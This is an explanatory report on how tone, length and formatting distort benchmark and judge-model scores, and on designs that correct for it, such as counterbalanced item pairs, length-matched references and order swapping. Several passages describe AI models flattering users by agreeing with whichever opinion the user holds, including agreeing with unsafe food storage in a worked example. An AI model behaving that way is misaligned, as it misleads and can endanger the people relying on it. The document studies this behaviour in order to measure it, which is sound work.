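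An audit also needs more than one rewriter, because a single model may have a habit that the judge likes or dislikes. If the fall appears with two rewriters from different developers, one model's quirks are a less likely explanation. The analyst should combine the results for each item before testing them, because two rewrites of the same 200 items are not 400 independent items. Rewriters from different developers can still share a bias. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all moved the essays in much the same direction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. A few dozen rewrites by people would therefore be a better safeguard than a third model.

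### Changing the wording of the prompts

A model's register also depends on how the question is worded. A model may joke in response to a prompt full of slang but answer a formal version seriously, so researchers who use only one wording per item can mistake a reaction to that wording for a stable trait. To control for this, they can write several versions of each prompt with the same meaning and check whether the score changes.

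Models often answer the same question differently each time, so a score can change even when the prompt doesn't. The control therefore needs to include repeats of the original prompt. In one small trial, GPT-4o-mini rewrote seven prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy in 26 ways, changing features such as formatting, spelling and sentiment. Fourteen models answered each original 20 times and each variation four times. For almost all the models, scores on the sycophancy prompts varied more between versions of a prompt than between repeats of the same version. The pattern was weaker on the honesty and persuasion prompts, and most of the variations had no consistent effect across models.

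The clearest exception was presenting the situation as hypothetical, which consistently raised sycophancy scores. But this arguably changes the question, since a model might reasonably be less careful when nobody will act on its advice. Prompt rewrites need the same human check on meaning as answer rewrites. Seven prompts are also far too few to show how often wording matters on a full benchmark.

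An analyst can check whether register is responsible for a drop in score by recording both the decision and the register of every answer. Suppose a model corrects a mistaken user under every wording of the prompt but jokes only when the prompt is casual, and its score drops only then. The scoring rule is probably penalising the jokes. If the model also starts agreeing with the user's mistake when the prompt is casual, at least part of the drop is justified.

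### Testing a benchmark on known behaviour

All the controls so far start from models whose true behaviour is uncertain. A review of the Animal Harm Benchmark (AHB) instead set the behaviour in advance and tested whether the benchmark detected it. AHB has 26 questions that bear on animal welfare, such as whether fish feel pain. A judge model checks the answers against criteria such as whether they consider the animals' interests. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better for animals.

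The review used five versions of Qwen3-32B. One was the unmodified model. Two had a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. One prompt cast the model as an antispeciesist, who rejects discrimination based on species, and the other as an orthodox Cartesian dualist, who regards animals as machines without minds. The last two versions had no such prompt but had been trained on a narrow set of examples to answer as if they did.

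| Version of Qwen3-32B | Score expected from a well-calibrated benchmark | AHB score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted as a dualist | 0 | 0.56 |
| Trained as a dualist | About the same as unmodified | Almost the same as unmodified |
| Unmodified | Near the middle | 0.79 |
| Trained as an antispeciesist | Slightly above unmodified | 0.82 |
| Prompted as an antispeciesist | 1 | 0.84 |

AHB ranked the versions correctly and detected even the slight effect of the antispeciesist training, but the scores covered only a small part of its scale. The unmodified model scored close to the top even though it praised a pigskin jacket.

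Training a model to behave a certain way doesn't guarantee that it will, so someone has to read its answers. The reviewer intended the dualist training to make the model worse for animals, but the trained model's answers were about as harmful as the unmodified model's. This version therefore became a test of whether AHB gives similar scores to similar behaviour.

The versions also differed in register. The prompted dualist wrote like a philosophy lecturer, and the prompted antispeciesist often moralised. AHB's criteria list phrases that the judge can look for, such as "capable of suffering", and some criteria include a balanced, helpful tone. The correct order could therefore come partly from vocabulary and tone, and comparing the five versions can't separate their effects from that of the models' concern for animals.

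One way to separate behaviour from register would be to add *register-only arms*, versions with the same behaviour and a different tone. This is a proposal, not an established method, and the AHB review did not include it. A researcher would have the unmodified model's answers rewritten in warm, dry and scholarly registers, with the same checks as in the audit above. The prompted dualist's and antispeciesist's answers would be rewritten in the same way, so that every behaviour appeared in every register. If the benchmark measured behaviour alone, scores would differ between behaviours but not between registers.

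The existing results suggest that even a difference of 0.03 would matter, because the antispeciesist training raised the score by only that much. If a warm rewrite of the unmodified answers raised the score as much, a developer who saw a rise of 0.03 after an update could not tell whether the model had become more considerate of animals or just friendlier. Some change would be legitimate on the criteria that mention tone, so the researcher should report those separately.

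## Designing tests in which register cancels out

Rewriting can show that register affected a score, but only after somebody has built and run the benchmark. A designer can instead choose items so that a warm or plain register gains about as many points as it loses. Questionnaire designers have long counterbalanced their items this way because some people agree with almost any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the survey researcher Krosnick, who defines *acquiescence* as a tendency to endorse any assertion "regardless of its content" and estimates the size of the effect at about 10%.

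### Statements that point both ways

In a questionnaire that measures how much someone worries, "I worry about things" is a *forward-keyed* item because agreeing with it raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is *reverse-keyed* because agreeing with it lowers the score. Someone who agrees with everything gains on one item and loses on the other.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

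$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The *response bias* $b_i$ is the respondent's habit of answering high or low whatever the item says. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so the trait moves the two answers in opposite directions while the bias moves them in the same direction. If $\bar R_f$ and $\bar R_r$ are the average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the estimates are

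$$\hat\theta_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f - \bar R_r), \qquad \hat b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f + \bar R_r) - m$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier might answer 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool", which gives a trait score of 4 and a bias score of 0. Someone who answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias score of +1. With only the forward-keyed item, the two would look equally worried.

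Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 chat models and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. People who scored high on a trait's forward-keyed items tended to score low on its reverse-keyed items, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among the models the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81, so a model that agreed with "I worry about things" tended to also agree with "I keep my cool". Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the non-noise variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five models gave every item the same number, but the correlations stayed positive without them.

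*Response orthogonality* is the share of items on which trait and bias point in opposite directions. Across 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking, this share correlated at −0.95 with the apparent consistency of the models' answers, compared with −0.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, a standard reliability coefficient reached 0.85 to 0.96 for the models, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a real trait. On balanced scales, the consistency fell to about zero. A model that always answers 4 looks perfectly consistent until half of the statements are reversed. Similarly, a chat benchmark would look reliable because of the model's warmth if warmth raised the score on every item.

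Response bias is only an analogue of register. The models had to reply with a single option from the scale, so their answers had no tone to judge. Some models leaned towards the high end and others towards the low end, and Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy explains the pattern. They also point out that statements about enjoying parties may mean little for a language model, which could be another reason why the traits varied so little. The 81–90% figure therefore doesn't show how much of a chat benchmark depends on tone, although the arithmetic carries over.

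### The same arithmetic for written answers

Let $T$ be the percentage of items that a model would pass if register made no difference. Suppose its register adds $R$ points on half of the items and takes away $R$ points on the other half. Then

$$S_{\text{helps}} = T + R, \qquad S_{\text{hurts}} = T - R$$

and so

$$T = \frac{S_{\text{helps}} + S_{\text{hurts}}}{2}, \qquad R = \frac{S_{\text{helps}} - S_{\text{hurts}}}{2}$$

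In a hypothetical honesty benchmark, the model being tested has a warm default register. When the truth is what the user hopes to hear, warmth and honesty favour the same answer, and the model passes 80% of items. When the truth is unwelcome, they favour different answers, and the model passes 50%. This gives $T = 65$ and $R = 15$.

If a share $p$ of the items are ones where the two agree, the overall score is

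$$S = T + (2p - 1)R$$

With 70% agreeing items, the benchmark score is 65 + 0.4 × 15 = 71. A plainer model that is just as honest might have an $R$ of −5, because its dry tone slightly lowers its score where the news is good and slightly raises it where the news is bad. That model scores 63 on the same benchmark. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the mix of items.

An analyst can correct for a 70/30 mix in an existing benchmark without adding items, by scoring the two groups separately and giving them equal weight. The result is slightly less precise than with a balanced set. For the warm model and 200 items, the standard error of $T$ is 3.6 points with 140 items of one type and 60 of the other, compared with 3.2 points with 100 of each.

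### Writing a pair of items

The safest way to build the two halves is to write items in pairs that differ as little as possible:

| | Warmth and honesty agree | Warmth and honesty conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | I've always kept my honey in a kitchen cupboard. My flatmate says it belongs in the fridge. I'm right, aren't I? | I've always kept my home-made garlic oil in a kitchen cupboard. My flatmate says it belongs in the fridge. I'm right, aren't I? |
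| Honest answer | Yes, honey keeps well at room temperature. | No, bacteria in the oil can produce the toxin that causes botulism. |
| Likely effect of a warm tone on the judge | The reply sounds like a confirmation, which is correct. | The reply sounds like approval, which is wrong. |

This pair suits a test of factual honesty but not a test of sycophancy, because it also cancels any real tendency to agree with the user. A model that always says yes passes every honey item and fails every garlic item, so $T$ and $R$ are both 50. In that case, $R$ measures sycophancy rather than tone.

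*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) used such pairs to detect sycophancy. In separate conversations, Buchan gave Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, opposite opinions on each of 25 topics. The model had a stable preference for books over films. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better and rejected the claim that films are better about as often. With only the first opinion, this preference would have looked like flattery. On seven topics, including cats and dogs, the model agreed with whichever side the user took.

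To cancel register in a sycophancy test, a designer has to keep the correct answer the same and vary the tone that the situation invites. For example, a nervous user cooking their first Christmas dinner plans to rinse the raw turkey to get rid of bacteria and asks if that's right. In the paired item, a user asks if the same advice is correct in a canteen's hygiene checklist. Both users are wrong, since rinsing spreads the bacteria. A judge will probably like a warm correction for the nervous cook but find it out of place for the checklist, while a model that gives in to users fails both items.

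Before testing any models, the designer should determine whether warmth helps or hurts the score on each item. At least two people can independently mark which effect they expect, and drop the items on which they disagree. They can then check the remaining items with a few matched rewrites, which are warm and plain versions of the same answer. If the judge gives the warm version a higher score, warmth helps on that item. The answers for this check should come from models that the benchmark won't compare.

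Choosing directions after seeing the results would be circular. In the extreme case, someone who labels every passed item "helps" and every failed item "hurts" would get a $T$ of 50 and an $R$ of 50 for any model. Meyer and colleagues similarly show that one can manufacture a personality profile for a model by selecting forward-keyed or reverse-keyed items.

### Comparing answers of the same length or style

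Unlike counterbalancing, which still lets register affect individual items, a matched comparison is meant to remove the difference from each item. Length is the simplest feature to match. AlpacaEval compares short and long answers to a prompt with the same baseline answer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that instead compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length band. GPT-4 wrote the references in five bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000.

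To test it, they gave GPT-4 three different instructions about how to answer, and collected verdicts from people as well as from the usual judge, which was also GPT-4. The figures are win rates in percent:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, people | AlpacaEval, judge | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AdapAlpaca, people | AdapAlpaca, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
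| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Human raters preferred concise answers 10.8% of the time against the standard baseline and 29.6% of the time against references of similar length. On AdapAlpaca, which uses the length-matched references, the model judge's win rates were within about one point of the human ones. The regression-based length correction gave concise answers a win rate 24 points above the human figure, and Hu and colleagues conclude that matching is much better.

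That comparison is not a fair test of the correction, which estimates what the judge would prefer if the answers were equally long. The human verdicts on AdapAlpaca are a better standard for it. The correction differs from them by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, and matching still does better.

The concise answers still fell far short of 50%, even though GPT-4 wrote both sides. One likely reason is that the bands are so wide that a 40-word answer and a 190-word reference fall into the same one. The instruction to keep to the crucial points may also have removed useful content.

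Hu and colleagues also measured how much a form of preference training improved the TÜLU 2 models. The largest model's win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, while the smallest model's rose by 4.7 and 3.2 points respectively. Length matching therefore removed about a sixth of the apparent improvement for the largest model and about a third for the smallest. AdapAlpaca doesn't match formatting or warmth, and it requires five reference answers for every item.

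To test a judge, a designer can match the whole style of two answers by taking both from one model. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the ones it got right only some of the time. Each of their 350 pairs contains one right and one wrong answer in the same default register. But GPT-4o found these questions hard, so the test may be unusually difficult for GPT-4o as a judge.

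The pairs in *Fairness or Fluency?* are even more closely matched. In one pair, two sentences describing an action as morally permissible differ only in a single phrase, which is "apart from its effects" in one and "only because of its effects" in the other. A judge can therefore prefer one sentence only for its content. Few behavioural items can be matched this closely.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) illustrates the choice between matching and opposing styles with two modified versions of JudgeBench. In one, GPT-4o polishes both answers separately, which preserves the balance of style between them. In the other, it pads only the wrong answer, to about one and a half times its original length, so that a preference for longer answers favours the wrong one.

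### Attractive wrong answers

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe an older benchmark, LLMBar. It contains 419 pairs of answers, in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other does not. In 319 of the pairs, the *adversarial* set, the wrong answer is often more polished or engaging. To make many of these, the researchers found a second instruction that resembled the original but asked for something different. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model, or sometimes a person, answered the second one to supply the wrong answer.

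They then discarded any pair that most of their ChatGPT-based judges got right, and checked the rest by hand. Experts agreed on the better answer 94% of the time. GPT-4 with a simple prompt was right on 93.5% of the 100 ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Adding general rules to the prompt, such as putting the instruction first, raised its accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 80.8%.

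An adversarial set alone is not counterbalanced. If the attractive answer were always wrong, a judge could get a perfect score by always choosing the less attractive one. The 20-point drop also can't be attributed to style alone, because the filtering kept pairs that were difficult for any reason.

*Fairness or Fluency?* reports an experiment on language in which the correct answer was in English in half of the comparisons and in another language in the other half. The paper measures each judge's preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. This difference is $2R$ in the notation above. When the question was in English, most judges preferred English answers, even though the prompt told them to disregard language. A test of register could use the same design with warm and plain answers.

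### Swapping the order

Pairwise tests also need to balance the order of the answers, since a judge may favour whichever comes first. The usual method is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time. In Soumik's version, a verdict counts only if the judge gives it both times, and a disagreement becomes a tie.

Current judges may have little position bias left to remove. When Soumik showed five judges two identical answers, the position bias score was at most 0.04. Judging each pair in both orders, and counting a split verdict as a tie, nonetheless raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%, probably because people had called 24% of those pairs ties. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong, and the same procedure reduced accuracy from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o. Giving half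 a point for a split verdict would avoid that penalty.

Zeng and colleagues showed GPT-4 its two conflicting arguments and asked for a final decision. On the adversarial pairs, this made its verdicts more consistent between orders (96.8%, compared with 91.0% for a simple prompt with the same rules) but no more accurate (80.3%, compared with 80.8%).

A test of register needs to present each pair of answers in both orders. Otherwise, a preference for the first answer could look like a preference for whichever style came first. Swapping the order doubles the number of judgements and does not remove the effect of register, since a judge that favours headings will choose the answer with headings in either position.

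### When the effects do not cancel

The derivation assumes that register helps on one half of the items exactly as much as it hurts on the other. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides data for checking this. Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o write right and wrong answers in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. They compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still uses this design to test a method of reducing bias in reward models.

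The table shows the percentage accuracy of four reward models. If the effects cancelled, the simple average of the second and fourth columns would equal the accuracy with the same style. The last column instead gives the average of the log odds, converted back to a percentage.

| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Simple average | Log-odds average |
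|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 68.6 | 70.0 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 62.6 | 69.4 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 63.7 |

The simple average is three to seven points too low for all four models. It also places Nemotron above Skywork, although Skywork is more accurate when the styles match. The main reason is that accuracy can't exceed 100%. Skywork starts at 74.7%, so a helpful style can add at most about 25 points, while an unhelpful one can subtract far more. Averaging log odds, which have no upper limit, restores the correct order and comes within half a point of the correct value for BTRM.

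SOLAR's effects remain unequal even in log odds. It loses ten points when the right answer is more elaborate but gains only two when the wrong answer is, perhaps partly because a concise version leaves out content.

Unequal effects are hard to notice without a neutral comparison. If a model's true score is 65, and its register adds 20 points on one half of the items and removes 10 on the other, the results are 85 and 55. The analyst then calculates $T = 70$ and $R = 15$ and cannot tell from these results that $T$ is 5 points too high. This could easily happen if the two halves covered different subjects. Claude Sonnet 4, as a judge, always preferred markdown in Soumik's mathematics pairs but had no preference in creative writing, so items from one subject could not balance items from the other. A third group of items on which register should make no difference would expose the problem, as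 the same-style comparisons do in RM-Bench.

Items balanced for warmth may still be unbalanced for other features of register. One model may be warm, another may joke and a third may put everything in bullet points. Balancing warmth, humour and formatting together requires eight combinations, which leaves 25 items for each in a benchmark of 200. Models may also adapt their register to the prompt. If the warm model turned sober whenever it had bad news, it would score 80 and 65, and the calculated $T$ would be 72.5. That score is fair only if the benchmark is meant to reward tact.

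Averaging over both label orders can also hide the bias it cancels. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each, and swapped the labels A and B on half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 runs, 20 with each order. It therefore chose each course of action exactly 50% of the time, the same average as a model with no preference between them. It kept to one letter across both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and on four when the researchers used a different connection to the model and let it reason first.

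Won and colleagues recommend publishing the share of such items next to the average. The equivalent for register is to publish $R$ next to $T$. A model that scores 65 on both halves has the same $T$ as one that scores 95 on one half and 35 on the other, but the two models are not interchangeable.

A balanced benchmark will usually differ from real use. If the truth is welcome in 90% of actual conversations, a model that scores 80% when it is welcome and 50% when it is unwelcome will pass 77% of them, compared with 65% on the balanced benchmark. A company deciding whether to deploy the model may care more about the 77%, which it can calculate only if the benchmark reports the two scores separately.

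### Cost and assumptions

Each way of dealing with register relies on an assumption that can fail:

| Method | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Counterbalanced items | Writing paired items and settling their direction in advance | Register helps and hurts by equal amounts |
| Length-matched references | Several reference answers for each item | Answers in the same band differ little in length, and the references are equally good at every length |
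| Regression adjustment | Very little once the votes exist | The measured features don't stand in for quality |
| Matched rewrites | Rewriting, human checks and a second round of judging | The rewrite changes only the register |

Counterbalancing does not require measuring an answer's warmth or altering its text. Most of the work comes before the first model is tested, and later models take no more work to test than on an ordinary benchmark. Counterbalancing is impractical on a site like Arena, where visitors write the prompts, so regression remains the obvious choice there.

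A designer can also combine the methods by counterbalancing the whole benchmark and then rewriting a sample of answers from each half in warm and plain versions. If the warm versions score 15 points higher than the plain ones on items where warmth should help and 15 points lower on items where it should hurt, the equal weighting is sound. If they gain 20 and lose 10, the designer knows the size of the error and can replace some items before publishing scores.
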